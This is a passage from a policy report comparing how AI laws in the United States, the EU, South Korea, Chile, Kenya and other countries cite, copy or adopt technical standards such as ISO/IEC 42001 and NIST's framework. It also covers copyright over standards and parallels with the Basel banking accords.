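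So the EU text that covers the evaluation of advanced models most fully has a weaker legal effect than a standard on quality management. A country whose laws cite neither would face an awkward choice between them if it wanted to borrow from Europe.

### State laws in the United States

Several American states have passed laws that refer to outside standards. In *Incentives or Obligations?*, a survey for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, Fryc finds that the same standard can have quite different effects in different states.

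| State law | What it does with standards | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, Responsible AI Governance Act | Offers a defence tied to NIST's AI risk framework or another recognised framework | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Colorado, SB 205 (original text) | Requires companies that use high-risk AI to follow NIST, ISO/IEC 42001 or a similar framework, and offers a defence | Postponed in 2025 to 30 June 2026; a later proposal removes the references |
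| California, Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Requires developers to publish how far they use national and international standards | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Requires developers to disclose how they handle outside standards | Signed in December 2025, then amended; start set for 1 January 2027 |
| Montana, SB 212 | Requires a risk framework that considers outside standards when AI runs critical infrastructure | Signed in April 2025 |

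The Texas defence helps a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with a framework the law accepts. A company that learns of its violation only when the state attorney general writes to it would have a harder time. The law names the most recent version of NIST's profile for generative AI, so the reference is undated. It also accepts any other "nationally or internationally recognized" framework, which probably includes ISO/IEC 42001.

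The effect of California's law is weaker than any described so far. A developer must publish its approach to standards, but the law names no particular standard and makes nothing conditional on following one. A company could write that it uses very few. Publication still has some value because outsiders, including people in countries whose laws don't cite AI safety standards, can read what a company says and compare it with what the company does.

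Colorado shows how easily a reference to an outside standard can be dropped. Its original AI act was the first in the country to require companies to align their risk management with NIST, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. The legislature postponed the act before it took effect, and a state working group then proposed a revision that didn't mention outside standards. Under that revision, a company that had paid for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to get the original act's defence would have gained little from it in Colorado.

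Many more bills follow these patterns. According to Fryc, bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would protect companies from product liability claims if they use outside standards, and a Washington State bill, HB 2157, comes closest to the European approach. It would presume that a company complies if it follows NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. These were proposals when Fryc wrote, and most state bills do not become law.

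### When no law mentions the standard

American courts can also use a standard that no legislature has cited. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and it considers what others in the industry do. In a South Carolina case from 2000, *Elledge v. Richland/Lexington School District Five*, a child was hurt on a school's playground equipment. The appeals court held that the jury should have heard about national playground safety standards, even though those standards did not bind the school.

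A hospital patient could try the same argument if a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose. Her lawyer would show the court ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST framework, point out that a careful company tests its systems and keeps records, and ask why this company did not. The company could use the same documents to show that it had been careful.

Fryc writes that courts are "already using" frameworks like NIST's to define the standard of care. The decisions he cites are about playgrounds, cruise ships and cars, so they are better evidence that courts will do this in AI cases than that they already do. That prediction is reasonable, since nothing in the older cases depends on the type of product. But the playground standards covered things a jury can picture, such as the equipment itself. ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company choose its own acceptable error rate, so a court could tell from it that the company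 should have set a rate, but not what the rate should have been.

Complying with a standard does not always protect a company from liability. In *Flax v. DaimlerChrysler* (2008), the Supreme Court of Tennessee upheld punitive damages against a carmaker that had followed industry standards, because the carmaker knew about a remaining danger and failed to warn people.

This route could matter in countries whose laws don't cite the standard, especially where courts use a similar test of reasonable care. It needs no new law or regulator, but the standard has an effect through the courts only if an injured person can pay for a lawyer, a court will hear a claim against a company that may have no office in the country, and an expert can explain the standard.

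### Who may change the law

A country that decides to cite a standard has to check whether its constitution allows an undated reference, which applies whatever version of the standard is current. An undated reference lets a body outside the legislature change the law by revising the standard. In AI, that body is usually a committee in which the country has little say.

Some courts have limited a legislature's power to adopt outside standards by reference. In 1919 the Supreme Court of Kansas struck down a law that required electrical wiring to follow the privately written National Electrical Code. The court reasoned that if the legislature wanted a rule from the code, it should copy that rule out and pass it. Austria's Constitutional Court has long held that a law may not refer to future versions of another authority's rules. US federal agencies face a similar limit, since their regulations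 may incorporate only the edition that the Office of the Federal Register has approved, not later revisions. British law is less strict, and statutes sometimes refer to documents "as amended from time to time".

Citing the latest version of a standard raises practical as well as constitutional worries. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework. People disagree about whether those topics belong there, but a legislature that had cited the latest version of the framework would have no say in the change.

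Dated references avoid this problem, because lawmakers can read the text before they vote. They work better for plugs than for chatbots, because the size of a pin can stay the same for decades, while a test for AI systems may be out of date before parliament finds time to replace it.

A law can get some of the benefits of both. In the EU, a public authority reviews each edition of a standard before it counts. A New York bill, S 1169, would let the state attorney general designate standards in addition to NIST's. Germany's Energy Industry Act requires installations to be safe and to respect the generally accepted rules of technology. It presumes that they do if they follow the technical rules of two private associations. The associations can revise their rules, but parliament keeps control of the legal duty itself.

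For a small country, the best choice is probably a dated reference that a ministry can update by approving new editions. Someone in the ministry would still have to read and understand each revision. If nobody can, the ministry will approve new editions without assessing them, and the reference will in effect be undated.

### Who may read the law

The other obstacle is copyright. Standards bodies fund much of their work by selling documents, and they usually keep charging for a standard after a law cites it. The online shop iTeh, for example, provides EN 18286 only to buyers. A start-up might be able to afford one standard, but a standard often cites several others that it may also need to buy. A patient who wants to know what tests the law required of her clinic's chatbot is unlikely to pay.

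In *James Elliott* (C-613/14, 2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal is part of EU law, so the Court can interpret it. A private body had written the standard, but the Commission had requested it, supervised the work and published the reference. The case began when James Elliott Construction sued Irish Asphalt for breach of contract, because a mineral in the crushed stone it had bought swelled and cracked the floors and ceilings of a building in Dublin. The Irish Supreme Court then asked the Court of Justice about the harmonised standard for such stone.

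The Court also held that the presumption in the EU's construction law did not bind the Irish courts when they decided whether the stone was good enough under ordinary sales law. Similarly, even if an AI system were presumed to comply with the AI Act, a customer could still win a claim against the company that the system was not what the contract promised.

If harmonised standards are part of the law, it is hard to justify charging people to read them. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that puts legal texts online, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the European Commission for four standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, citing the commercial interests of the standards bodies, and the EU's General Court agreed. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned both decisions in *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (C-588/21 P). It found an overriding public interest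 in disclosure, because people need to be able to find out what the law requires and check whether a product complies.

The ruling concerned requests for access to documents that the Commission holds. The Court did not decide whether harmonised standards can have copyright, so the ruling is narrower than headlines about "free standards" suggested. Its reasoning should cover EN 18286, now that the Official Journal cites that standard. But a right to read a standard does not necessarily include a right to translate it, put it on a website or build it into software.

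*Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) reports that ISO and IEC responded with their own case, T-631/24, which leaves it uncertain whether the current funding of harmonised standards can last. ISO and IEC have a direct interest because European standards often reuse their texts, so free access to the European versions would in effect give those texts away.

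In the United States, three standards publishers led by the American Society for Testing and Materials (ASTM) sued the non-profit Public.Resource.Org for copyright infringement in 2013, because it had posted hundreds of standards that government rules incorporate by reference. Ten years later, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that posting incorporated standards for non-commercial purposes is fair use, an exception to copyright. The court reasoned that the non-profit was telling people what the law is, and that the publishers had not shown clear harm to their sales. It did not extend the exception to standards that no law had incorporated. As in Europe, the court left open whether a standard loses its copyright when it becomes law.

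In a later case, in 2024, a federal judge in Philadelphia refused to order UpCodes, a company that publishes building codes online, to take down ASTM standards while the case continued. The judge thought that UpCodes, too, would probably succeed with a fair use defence, even though it makes money from its website. ASTM appealed.

Courts disagree about whether the public must have free access to standards cited in law. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands held in 2012 that standards cited in the Dutch building rules were not themselves generally binding regulations, so the state did not have to publish them free of charge and they kept their copyright.

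The publishers' argument has some merit, because writing standards costs money and someone else would have to pay if sales disappeared. Governments could pay, or the large technology companies that already send most of the experts could, which would give those companies even more influence. Higher membership fees would be especially bad for the countries that are missing from the committees today.

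None of these rulings applies outside the EU and the United States. If Ghana cited ISO/IEC 42001 in a law, Ghana's copyright law and constitution would determine who could read it for free. The government could try to buy a licence for everyone in the country or ask for a free read-only version. It could also write the requirements in its own words, since copyright protects the wording of a standard and not the ideas in it. That takes longer, and companies would then have to check whether the Ghanaian text still meant the same as the original. A government has the most bargaining power before it passes the law, because afterwards everyone in the country has to comply with the standard however much a copy costs.

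## What AI laws in other countries cite, copy or leave out

Governments in countries without a leading AI developer are writing rules for models that companies elsewhere have built. Most give outside standards less legal effect than Texas or the EU does. Some copy the categories of a foreign law without its standards, and others write a general duty and leave the technical detail to a ministry.

### A mapping of twenty jurisdictions

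Schwab and colleagues compared the rules on general-purpose AI in the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions. The nineteen are the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Germany and France in Europe; South Korea, Japan, Taiwan, Singapore, India and Australia in Asia and the Pacific; Canada, Brazil, Peru and Chile in the Americas; South Africa, Nigeria and Kenya in Africa; and Israel and the United Arab Emirates in the Middle East. They chose places where no local company had trained a frontier model by 30 July 2026. They set the frontier at 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in California's law. France, home to Mistral, and Canada, home to Cohere, were borderline cases, but both companies' models fall below that threshold on estimated compute.

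Five researchers found 382 provisions in 101 documents, covering four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating or verifying AI, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They worked from official texts and included strategies, guidance and bills as well as laws in force. A document qualified if it defined general-purpose AI or a related class such as generative AI, or if its provisions dealt with risks specific to such models. The researchers left out defence, court rulings and most voluntary codes. The AI model Claude helped find and classify most of the provisions, and a researcher checked each one against the original.

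The team recorded a "confirmed absence" in an area only after it had searched every type of official source, found nothing, and shown its report on the country to an outside expert, who knew of no further document. South Africa, which withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026, has confirmed absences in all four areas. A confirmed absence is more informative than a blank in an ordinary tracker, which can mean either that no rule exists or that nobody looked. The team could still have missed documents, especially those in Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean, for which it depended on AI translation.

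The total of 205 absences is hard to interpret. Twenty jurisdictions and four areas make only 80 combinations, and the summary table leaves 20 of those empty if we count only domestic rules for France and Germany. The 205 must come from a finer count. The paper is a working draft, and its text and table are inconsistent on whether Taiwan has any provisions on evaluation, so the broad pattern is safer to rely on than any single number.

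### How much of it is binding

Of the 382 provisions, 85 (22%) are in binding law that is in force. The EU has 26 of them, Brazil 18, the United Kingdom 12 and South Korea 8. The other 21 are in Australia, Canada, India, Peru, Singapore, Taiwan and a financial free zone in Dubai. Japan, Israel, Switzerland, Kenya, Chile, Nigeria and South Africa have none. France and Germany have none of their own, but EU law applies there directly.

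Even the binding provisions mostly don't cover the companies that build models. All twelve British ones come from two laws, on online safety and on crime and policing, and none puts a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model. Brazil's come from criminal, electoral and judicial rules, including a resolution on how courts may use AI. The researchers counted that resolution as hard law but labelled it soft law in their reference list, so the 22% depends partly on how they classified borderline texts. It also depends on how legislators divide their laws. The researchers usually made one record per section, so a country that spreads a duty over five sections gets a higher count than one that puts it in one.

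Only five of the twenty binding instruments define general-purpose AI or a related class. Some rules, such as a ban on sexual images of children, hardly need a definition because they can work without specifying what kind of software made the images. A duty to test models before release needs one more, because a company has to know whether its model is covered.

In the sample, only the EU and South Korea use a measurable property of a model to decide whether it is subject to extra duties. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer can argue otherwise. South Korea's threshold is ten times higher, and a system must also use state-of-the-art technology and pose a risk of broad and serious harm. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would normally be subject to the extra duties in the EU but not in South Korea.

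A document can also have more practical force than its legal form suggests. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". In Chile, the consumer agency recommended that businesses be open about their use of AI. Industry resisted at first, but chatbots on shopping sites there now identify themselves as AI. A bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks its licence. These examples come from a few interviews and expert reviews, so nobody knows how common they are. They are probably not typical, since about half of the recommendations in the dataset are backed only by the issuing body's authority to publish advice.

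### Where the technical detail comes from

Schwab and colleagues' database records a reference from one document to another only if both are in the dataset. They did not set out to count citations of technical standards, and the database would not record a law's reference to ISO/IEC 42001, which is outside the dataset. Only two of the 144 public bodies they list are standards bodies.

Most provisions that call for safety testing leave room for a standard, because they do not specify a method, a passing score or what happens if a system fails. The table shows who would supply those details in eight countries, four with an AI law and four with a bill.

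| Country | Text | Source of technical detail |
|---|---|---|
| **Enacted** | | |
| South Korea | AI Framework Act, in force since January 2026 | Ministry notices and guidelines |
| Japan | AI promotion act of 2025 | Government guidelines that follow international norms in general |
| Taiwan | AI Basic Act, passed in December 2025 | A ministry's risk framework, which should draw on international standards in general |
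| Vietnam | AI law, in force since March 2026 | Government rules and conformity assessment for high-risk systems |
| **Bills** | | |
| Brazil | Bill 2338/2023, passed by the Senate | Partly sector authorities, which would set the deadline for incident reports |
| Chile | AI bill of 2024, passed by the lower house | Duties modelled on the EU's AI Act |
| Kenya | AI Bill 2026, in committee | A regulator that would accredit AI auditors |
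| Nigeria | Digital economy bill of 2025, in committee | A regulator that would accredit AI auditors |

No provision in the table ties a duty to a numbered standard. Those in Japan and Taiwan come closest, but they mention international norms or standards only in general terms, which is much weaker than even an undated reference to a named standard. If a Taiwanese official drew on NIST's framework and ignored ISO/IEC 42001, it would be hard to argue that she had broken the law.

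A ministry's power to fill in the detail can matter more than the text of the law. Under Article 32 of South Korea's Act, the science minister decides by public notice how companies must carry out their safety duties. The minister could name ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on AI risk, in such a notice without asking the National Assembly. South Korea's rules would then cite an AI standard, although the Act itself would not have changed.

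*Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) translates Articles 31 to 35 of South Korea's Act, which contain its main duties. None of these articles cites a standard. Article 34 requires companies that offer "high-impact" AI, such as systems for hiring or medical devices, to manage risks, provide for human oversight and keep records. The minister publishes the details and may recommend that companies follow them. Companies that take equivalent measures, as defined by decree, are treated as having complied. This rule somewhat resembles a presumption of conformity, but the government decides what is equivalent and standards bodies have no right to take part.

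A standard could still shape what Korean companies do through the guideline on these duties, because the ministry asked the Telecommunications Technology Association, which also writes technical standards, to draft it. The Act also has a separate article on standardisation, and DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* lists setting standards for AI technology among the ways the Act supports industry.

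The Kenyan and Nigerian bills could also bring in standards through audits. An accredited auditor needs requirements to audit against, and writing new ones takes experts and years. ISO/IEC 42001 is already available, as are the rules for bodies that certify against it. If either bill passes, its regulator may well choose them for convenience. This is a guess, since neither regulator exists yet.

### Does Korea's Article 30 bind developers?

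Schwab and colleagues write in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU "imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer". They later count two binding evaluation provisions that reach the company that built the model, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act. The two statements conflict, and Article 30 itself supports the abstract.

The Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) lists the article's official English heading as "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness". According to Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*, the minister "may support" organisations that act voluntarily. Under the article, companies should also try to have high-impact AI verified or certified before offering it, and public bodies should give certified products priority.

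These obligations are weak. Suppose a company that sells software for ranking job applicants asks a certifier for a price, decides it is too high and puts the software on sale without certification. The company has made some effort, and a regulator would struggle to show that it was not enough. Similarly, Article 35 says a company "shall endeavor" to assess how its high-impact AI affects people's fundamental rights, and public bodies give priority to products that have been assessed in this way.

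According to Park, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group representing Microsoft, OpenAI and others, asked the government in 2025 to keep outside certification and verification voluntary. However, the priority given to certified products could give a company that sells to ministries a stronger reason to get certified than any fine would.

Article 32 is a better candidate for a binding duty on developers. It applies to AI systems above the 10²⁶ threshold that also meet the other two conditions. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety accidents, and submit the results to the minister. Schwab and colleagues classify these duties as risk assessment, not evaluation. The two overlap, because it is difficult to assess what a model might do without testing it. If the minister's notice requires particular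 tests, South Korea will in effect have a binding evaluation duty. A draft of the notice was out for consultation in summer 2026.

The duty would fall on very few companies. Park writes that no Korean model had reached the threshold and that probably only a few American ones had, such as recent versions of GPT and Grok. A foreign company above a certain size must appoint a representative in South Korea, whose tasks include submitting the safety results, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. The ministry therefore has someone in Seoul to contact about a model trained in California, while most countries have no such contact.

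The penalties under South Korea's AI Basic Act are light. Fines stop at 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the science ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it will investigate only serious cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights abuses. Article 32 requires companies to send their test results to the minister but does not mention publishing them, so Korean users may never see them.

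### Copying the categories without the standards

Chile's bill is the clearest case of one legislature adopting another's categories. A Chilean expert told Schwab and colleagues that the government's latest text was closely modelled on the EU's AI Act. Like the Act, it sorts AI systems by risk, and it would require evaluations from both those who supply the systems and those who use them in their work.

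A law copied from the EU's AI Act lacks the system of standards that supports the original. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate to an "appropriate" level, a vague word that harmonised standards are meant to define in practice. Chile could copy the word into its own law, but the harmonised standards have no legal force there. If a Chilean bank used AI to reject loan applications, the bank, the regulator and eventually a judge would each have to decide how many wrongful rejections are too many. They could consult the European standard but would not have to.

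A copied law also does not change when the original does. When the EU postponed its high-risk duties in July 2026, Chile's bill stayed as it was. Copying is like a dated reference in this way, except that it names no document that a ministry could update.

Copying European law saves drafting time, and a company that has prepared its paperwork for Europe can reuse much of it. Judges and officials can learn from European guidance. Okolo and Raji report the main objections, which are that countries differ in their social norms, economies and capacity to enforce rules. The last objection is probably the most serious for a law like Chile's, because vague duties need a well-staffed regulator to interpret them.

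The lower house of Chile's congress has passed an AI bill, but the two experts interviewed did not expect it to go much further in its present form. Academics, companies and civil society groups had all opposed the government's text at public hearings, and the administration that took office in March 2026 has not pushed for the bill.

South Korea is now enforcing an AI Act that borrows from several places. Park traces the Act's overall structure to the EU, the term "high-impact AI" to a Canadian bill, and part of the article on the largest models to California's SB 1047. The Canadian bill lapsed in January 2025, and California's governor vetoed SB 1047, although the state later passed a related law.

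The Korean legislature also left out the EU's bans on certain AI practices and set lower fines, as Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* notes. Park mainly criticizes the Act for not separating the companies that develop AI from those that use it in their business, and for mostly protecting "users" instead of everyone whom a system affects. Under the ministry's guidelines, an employer that buys hiring software is a user. The developer therefore owes its duties to the employer, even where they keep their European wording, and the applicant whom the software rejects gets very little protection. In the EU, the employer would have duties of its own.

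Park led a group that drafted changes to the Act, so he is not neutral, but he quotes the articles in full and readers can see the difference for themselves. He says the copying happened because the ministry wanted a law quickly and civic groups pressed for European-style protection. When the bill reached the legislature's judiciary committee, the chairman proposed passing it first and fixing it later. Park now advises other countries to rely on international industry standards for flexibility instead of leaving legal duties unclear.

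Countries that copy from Europe mostly copy the high-risk category. Schwab and colleagues found that South Korea was the only jurisdiction in their sample to have taken up the EU's separate category for general-purpose models. The borrowed rules therefore depend on what a system is used for, such as hiring or lending, and seldom on what the underlying model can do. A law of this kind might require tests of a bank's loan software without requiring anyone to check whether the model inside it could help someone build a weapon.

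Some legislatures have neither copied nor cited AI safety standards. A 2023 Nigerian bill would have required risk assessments but, unlike the EU's Act, set no levels of risk, and Okolo and Raji found that it lacked technical specifications. Developers would have had to assess their systems without knowing which risks counted as serious or how to measure them. The African Union's strategy shares some wording with the EU's Act but groups risks differently, which suggests that policymakers can borrow a law's wording without adopting its priorities.

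Switzerland has mostly waited to regulate AI. An expert who reviewed the mapping attributed its lack of rules on general-purpose AI to reliance on the EU's Act, which also applies to Swiss companies that sell in the EU. This requires almost nothing of the Swiss government, but Swiss authorities cannot enforce the Act, and it protects people in Switzerland only as long as companies give them the same product they sell in the EU. The government has said it will draft a bill by the end of 2026 to carry out the Council of Europe's AI convention.

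### How banking rules spread

Banking is probably the best-known case of countries adopting rules they had no part in writing. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision brings together central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions. Its standards are not legally binding, even on its members. In 1988 the committee agreed that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, with riskier assets counting for more. More than a hundred countries eventually adopted this first accord, most of them without a seat on the committee.

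The later versions, Basel II (2004) and Basel III (after the 2008 financial crisis), are far more complicated, and their drafters had large international banks in mind. It is not obvious why a poor country with small banks would want them. For *The Politics of Banking Regulation in Developing Countries* (2020), the political scientist Emily Jones and colleagues looked for reasons in ten countries and the West African monetary union.

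Researchers found that countries often adopted the Basel banking rules mainly for reasons other than their quality. Politicians in countries such as Ghana and Rwanda hoped that adopting them would impress foreign investors. Supervisors met colleagues from abroad at conferences and training courses, where following Basel was a mark of professional standing. Banks that wanted to open branches in other countries needed to reassure the supervisors there. In West Africa, the International Monetary Fund also applied pressure.

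Ten of the eleven cases moved at least some way towards Basel II or III, often choosing the parts that suited them. Ethiopia, whose government wanted to keep directing credit itself, did not. Angola adopted rules that its supervisor then enforced weakly, partly because powerful people had interests in the banks. Vietnam also had a wide gap between its rules and its practice. The book calls such gaps "mock compliance". Counting only the laws on the books would have overestimated how far the standards had reached.

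Some of these motives exist in AI. A government may hope that a modern AI law will attract investors, and officials meet at summits and in networks of AI institutes. A country could also engage in mock compliance by passing a law modelled on the EU's and never hiring anyone to enforce it.

AI standards differ from the Basel accords in several ways, most of which make them harder to adopt. The first Basel accord set a minimum capital ratio of 8%, and a supervisor in Accra could calculate whether a bank had reached it, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 lets each company choose its own acceptable error rate. Countries that adopted Basel already had a bank supervisor that could revoke licences, but of the 31 bodies in the mapping that governments created specifically for AI, only four have enforcement powers, and one of those exists only in Kenya's bill.

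Outside pressure is also weaker than in banking. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank regularly assess how well countries supervise their banks, using principles from the Basel Committee. No comparable body checks a country's AI law against ISO/IEC 42001. A Kenyan bank that expands abroad also has reason to want Kenya's rules to look sound. The most advanced AI models, however, come from foreign companies that gain little from a strict Kenyan AI law.

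AI standards may gain more from spreading through banking supervision than from imitating it. Schwab and colleagues found five documents on AI from financial authorities, in India, Israel, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. None is a statute, but four of them contain 15 of the 55 recommendations in the dataset that come from a body able to enforce them. Banks respond to these authorities because they already depend on them for other things.

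A supervisor can use its relationship with a bank to ask how the bank tested the chatbot that advises its customers, and a standard would give both sides a common list of questions. The supervisor usually has no comparable authority over the company that built the model. If the bank does not know how that company tested the model, the supervisor can tell the bank to find out or to stop using the chatbot.

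## National standards bodies adopt the text without a law

A national standards body can publish an international AI standard as its own, even if the country's legislature has never discussed one. A bank supervisor looking for questions to ask about a chatbot may therefore find that her country already has a national AI standard. Companies remain free to ignore it, but buyers, regulators and courts can use it.

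### Identical adoption

On 16 February 2024, 60 days after ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, Standards Australia (2024) announced that it had adopted the text as AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023. Standards Australia is a private non-profit company, and the Australian parliament did not vote on the decision.

ISO and IEC have a common guide for such adoptions. In an identical adoption, the national body may add its own cover, number, foreword and informational notes, correct misprints, and replace decimal commas with points, but it may not change a requirement. An adoption that changes a requirement counts as "modified", and the body has to list and explain the differences. An Australian company that conforms to the Australian version of 42001 therefore also conforms to the original.

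ISO members can adopt its standards even if they didn't help write them, unless they are in the cheapest membership class. Brazil, like India, adopted ISO/IEC 42001 in 2024, under the name ABNT NBR ISO/IEC 42001. China published it that year under the number GB/T 45081, which doesn't show where the text came from.

In Kenya, the National Standards Council approves standards, which take effect when the government's gazette publishes their numbers and titles. The Kenya Gazette's *Gazette Notice No. 8879* (July 2024) lists a framework for the life cycle of AI data and guidance on evaluating the quality of AI systems, alongside standards for flavoured honey and school chalk. Its *Gazette Notice No. 2107* (February 2025) adds reports on bias in AI and on ways of using AI, as well as four parts of the software-testing series that ISO/IEC 42119-2 builds on.

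Some of these texts were already old when Kenya adopted them. The report on bias dates from 2021, and the July notice includes a hi-fi standard from 1977. Kenya also adopts a specific edition of each text, so a later revision has no effect there until the council acts. According to the Kenya Gazette's *Gazette Notice No. 15384* (2025), Kenya kept its 1999 vocabulary for shipping containers until October 2025, although ISO had published a new edition in 2024. A delay of a year or so matters little for shipping vocabulary, but an AI testing method might be obsolete by then.

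Adoption creates no legal duty by itself. Standards Australia told companies that following 42001 would help them "ensure regulatory compliance". That claim is too strong. A good management system can help a company keep track of its legal duties, but the company can still break the law.

Adoption gives people in the country a text they can buy locally and cite by a national number. CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, suggests that ISO/IEC 42001 could guide governments that have not yet written AI rules. The Australian government used the standard in a similar way in September 2024, when it published a voluntary AI safety standard that drew on the Australian version of 42001.

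A government can also make an adopted standard mandatory later. Kenya's Standards Act allows an order that sets a date after which nobody may make or sell a product covered by a standard unless the product complies. The Act was written with goods in mind, so it is not obvious how such an order would apply to a chatbot. Kenya Bureau of Standards' *The Re Drafted Standards Bill 2025 Post Public Participation* (2025) would make this clearer by counting the "integration" of AI into goods or services as manufacture. Under that wording, a Nairobi company that builds an American model into its product could be a manufacturer without having trained the model.

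### Kenya's draft code of practice

Kenya has also drafted an AI standard of its own. Kenya Bureau of Standards' *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Code of Practice for AI Applications* (2024), known as DKS 3007:2024, is for any organisation that provides or uses AI. The public could comment on the draft from 8 April to 13 June 2024, according to the bureau's *Public Review Cover Letter DKS 3007 2024 AI Code of Practice* (2024). TBT WTO Indonesia's *Notification Detail :: G/TBT/N/KEN/1604* records that Kenya also notified the World Trade Organization.

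Fourteen organisations sat on the committee, with the bureau as secretariat. They included the airports authority, two universities, the national library service, a sugar company, the local association of IT auditors, several small technology firms and a council in the president's office. No bank or hospital was a member, nor was any company that builds the leading models. The members could judge what a Kenyan organisation might be able to do, but none could say what a foreign developer would be willing to disclose.

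Most of the draft's substance comes from elsewhere:

| Document | How the draft uses it |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989:2022 | Normative reference for terms and roles |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | Normative reference for the qualities an AI system should have |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Normative reference for managing risk |
| ISO/IEC TR 24368 | Normative reference for ethical and social concerns |
| ISO/IEC 42001, 5338 and 5339 | Credited in the foreword |
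| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Credited in the foreword |
| EU AI Act, "March 2024" | Credited in the foreword |
| Canada's voluntary code on generative AI (2023) | Not credited, but the wording matches |

The normative references matter most, because some or all of their content becomes part of the Kenyan code. The draft cites all four under their Kenyan numbers, such as KS ISO/IEC 23894. Only the reference to 22989 specifies an edition. The other three refer to the latest edition, presumably the latest Kenyan one, so the National Standards Council would decide when a revision applies to users of the code. But these references add few firm requirements, since ISO/IEC 23894 only gives guidance and TR 24368 is an overview.

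Crediting a document in the foreword does not make it a requirement. A company could follow the Kenyan code without having an ISO/IEC 42001 management system or complying with the EU AI Act. The Act was not yet law when the draft code went out for comment, because the European Parliament had approved it in March 2024 but the Council of the EU had not.

Canada published its code in September 2023 as a stopgap until parliament passed an AI bill, which never became law. The Kenyan draft repeats the code's testing measures and several of its transparency measures almost word for word. It also repeats a passage on who should apply them, but changes the reference to the bill. The Canadian text names the bill and refers to measures that companies should take before it became law. The Kenyan version has "in advance of binding regulation pursuant to existing Artificial Intelligence and Data regulations",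 which is hard to interpret, because companies would not need to prepare for regulations that already exist. South Korea took the term "high-impact AI" from the same Canadian bill.

The same passage limits the measures to companies that develop or manage widely available generative AI, but the draft's opening sets its scope as every organisation that provides or uses any AI. A hospital that uses software to read X-rays could not tell whether all of the measures apply to it.

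Long chains of references can also break when one of the standards is revised. The draft relies on KS ISO/IEC 25010 for two lists of qualities, one covering the product itself and the other, "quality in use", covering how well it serves people in practice. In July 2024, about a month after the comment period ended, Kenya adopted a new edition of 25010 that covers only the product. Quality in use had moved to KS ISO/IEC 25019, which Kenya adopted in the same notice. The draft's reference to 25010 is undated, so it now leads to a document without the second list. An editor who noticed the problem could fix it quickly.

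### Testing and control without thresholds

The draft is more specific about testing than ISO/IEC 42001. Before deployment, an organisation should test its system with a wide variety of methods, across different tasks and contexts. It should carry out red teaming, assess the risk of cyberattacks and compare the system's performance with "recognized standards", which the draft does not name. It should also record the results, including cases where the system failed.

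Many Kenyan organisations could not do everything the Kenya Bureau of Standards draft recommends, because they rent models that run on a foreign company's computers. The draft names two techniques, FGSM and PGD, as examples of adversarial tests. Both calculate small changes to an input that will mislead a model, and they normally require access to the model's internal workings, which a Nairobi company renting a closed model does not have. The company also could not document the model's layers or training settings, which the draft recommends too. It could still do the red teaming that matters most for a chatbot, which is to have people write hostile prompts in English, Swahili and Sheng, the slang of Nairobi, and record the answers.

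The draft defines controllability as an outside agent's ability to intervene in how a system works. To achieve it, organisations should test the system in various scenarios, monitor it in use, keep people involved and step in if problems arise. They should also decide who controls which system when several parties share responsibility. A hospital, its software supplier and a model developer would do well to settle this in advance. The draft does not specify how quickly a person must be able to intervene. Some of its other advice would be difficult for anyone to follow, such as creating ways to ensure AI systems "understand and follow human values", which researchers at the leading developers are still working on.

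Organisations also choose their own thresholds. The advice on bias is to "set appropriate thresholds for acceptable bias levels" and write them down. A lender could follow this advice fully whether it accepts a gap of one percentage point or 20 between the approval rates of two equally creditworthy groups.

A general code has good reasons not to set numerical limits. The right limit for a crop-advice app would be wrong for a cancer test, and a committee of 14 organisations could hardly set limits for every use. But the committee could have required organisations to publish their own limits, so that borrowers, for example, could compare lenders. The draft recommends regular public reports on performance and incidents, but not on the limits.

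Conformance is also easy to claim, because an organisation only has to "commit to adopting the identified measures". The draft requires neither an audit nor evidence that the organisation has adopted them. In this respect it is weaker than ISO/IEC 42001, where an outside certifier can at least check conformance.

### Was the code finished?

The bureau intended to finish the code in early 2025. According to Musumba's *Validation of DKS 3007 Code of Practice for Artificial Intelligence*, officials, academics, companies and civil society groups met in Nairobi from 10 to 13 January to review the public comments. The British Foreign Office paid for the workshop. The next step was to declare the final version, KS 3007:2025, in the gazette in March or April.

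It is unclear whether this happened. *AI laws and regulation in Kenya*, a guide by the law firm CMS that covers events up to at least March 2025, describes the code as "yet to be finalised and gazetted". The code is not among the standards that the council declared in October 2025, though the council may have declared it in another notice.

The final version may also be better than the draft, which was visibly unfinished in 2024. The draft had two annexes labelled C, footnote numbers without footnotes, and a list of records for a pneumonia detector that the text never introduced. Public consultation is meant to catch such errors, but in the meantime a company that wanted to follow the code had only the draft to work from.

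### Public purchasing

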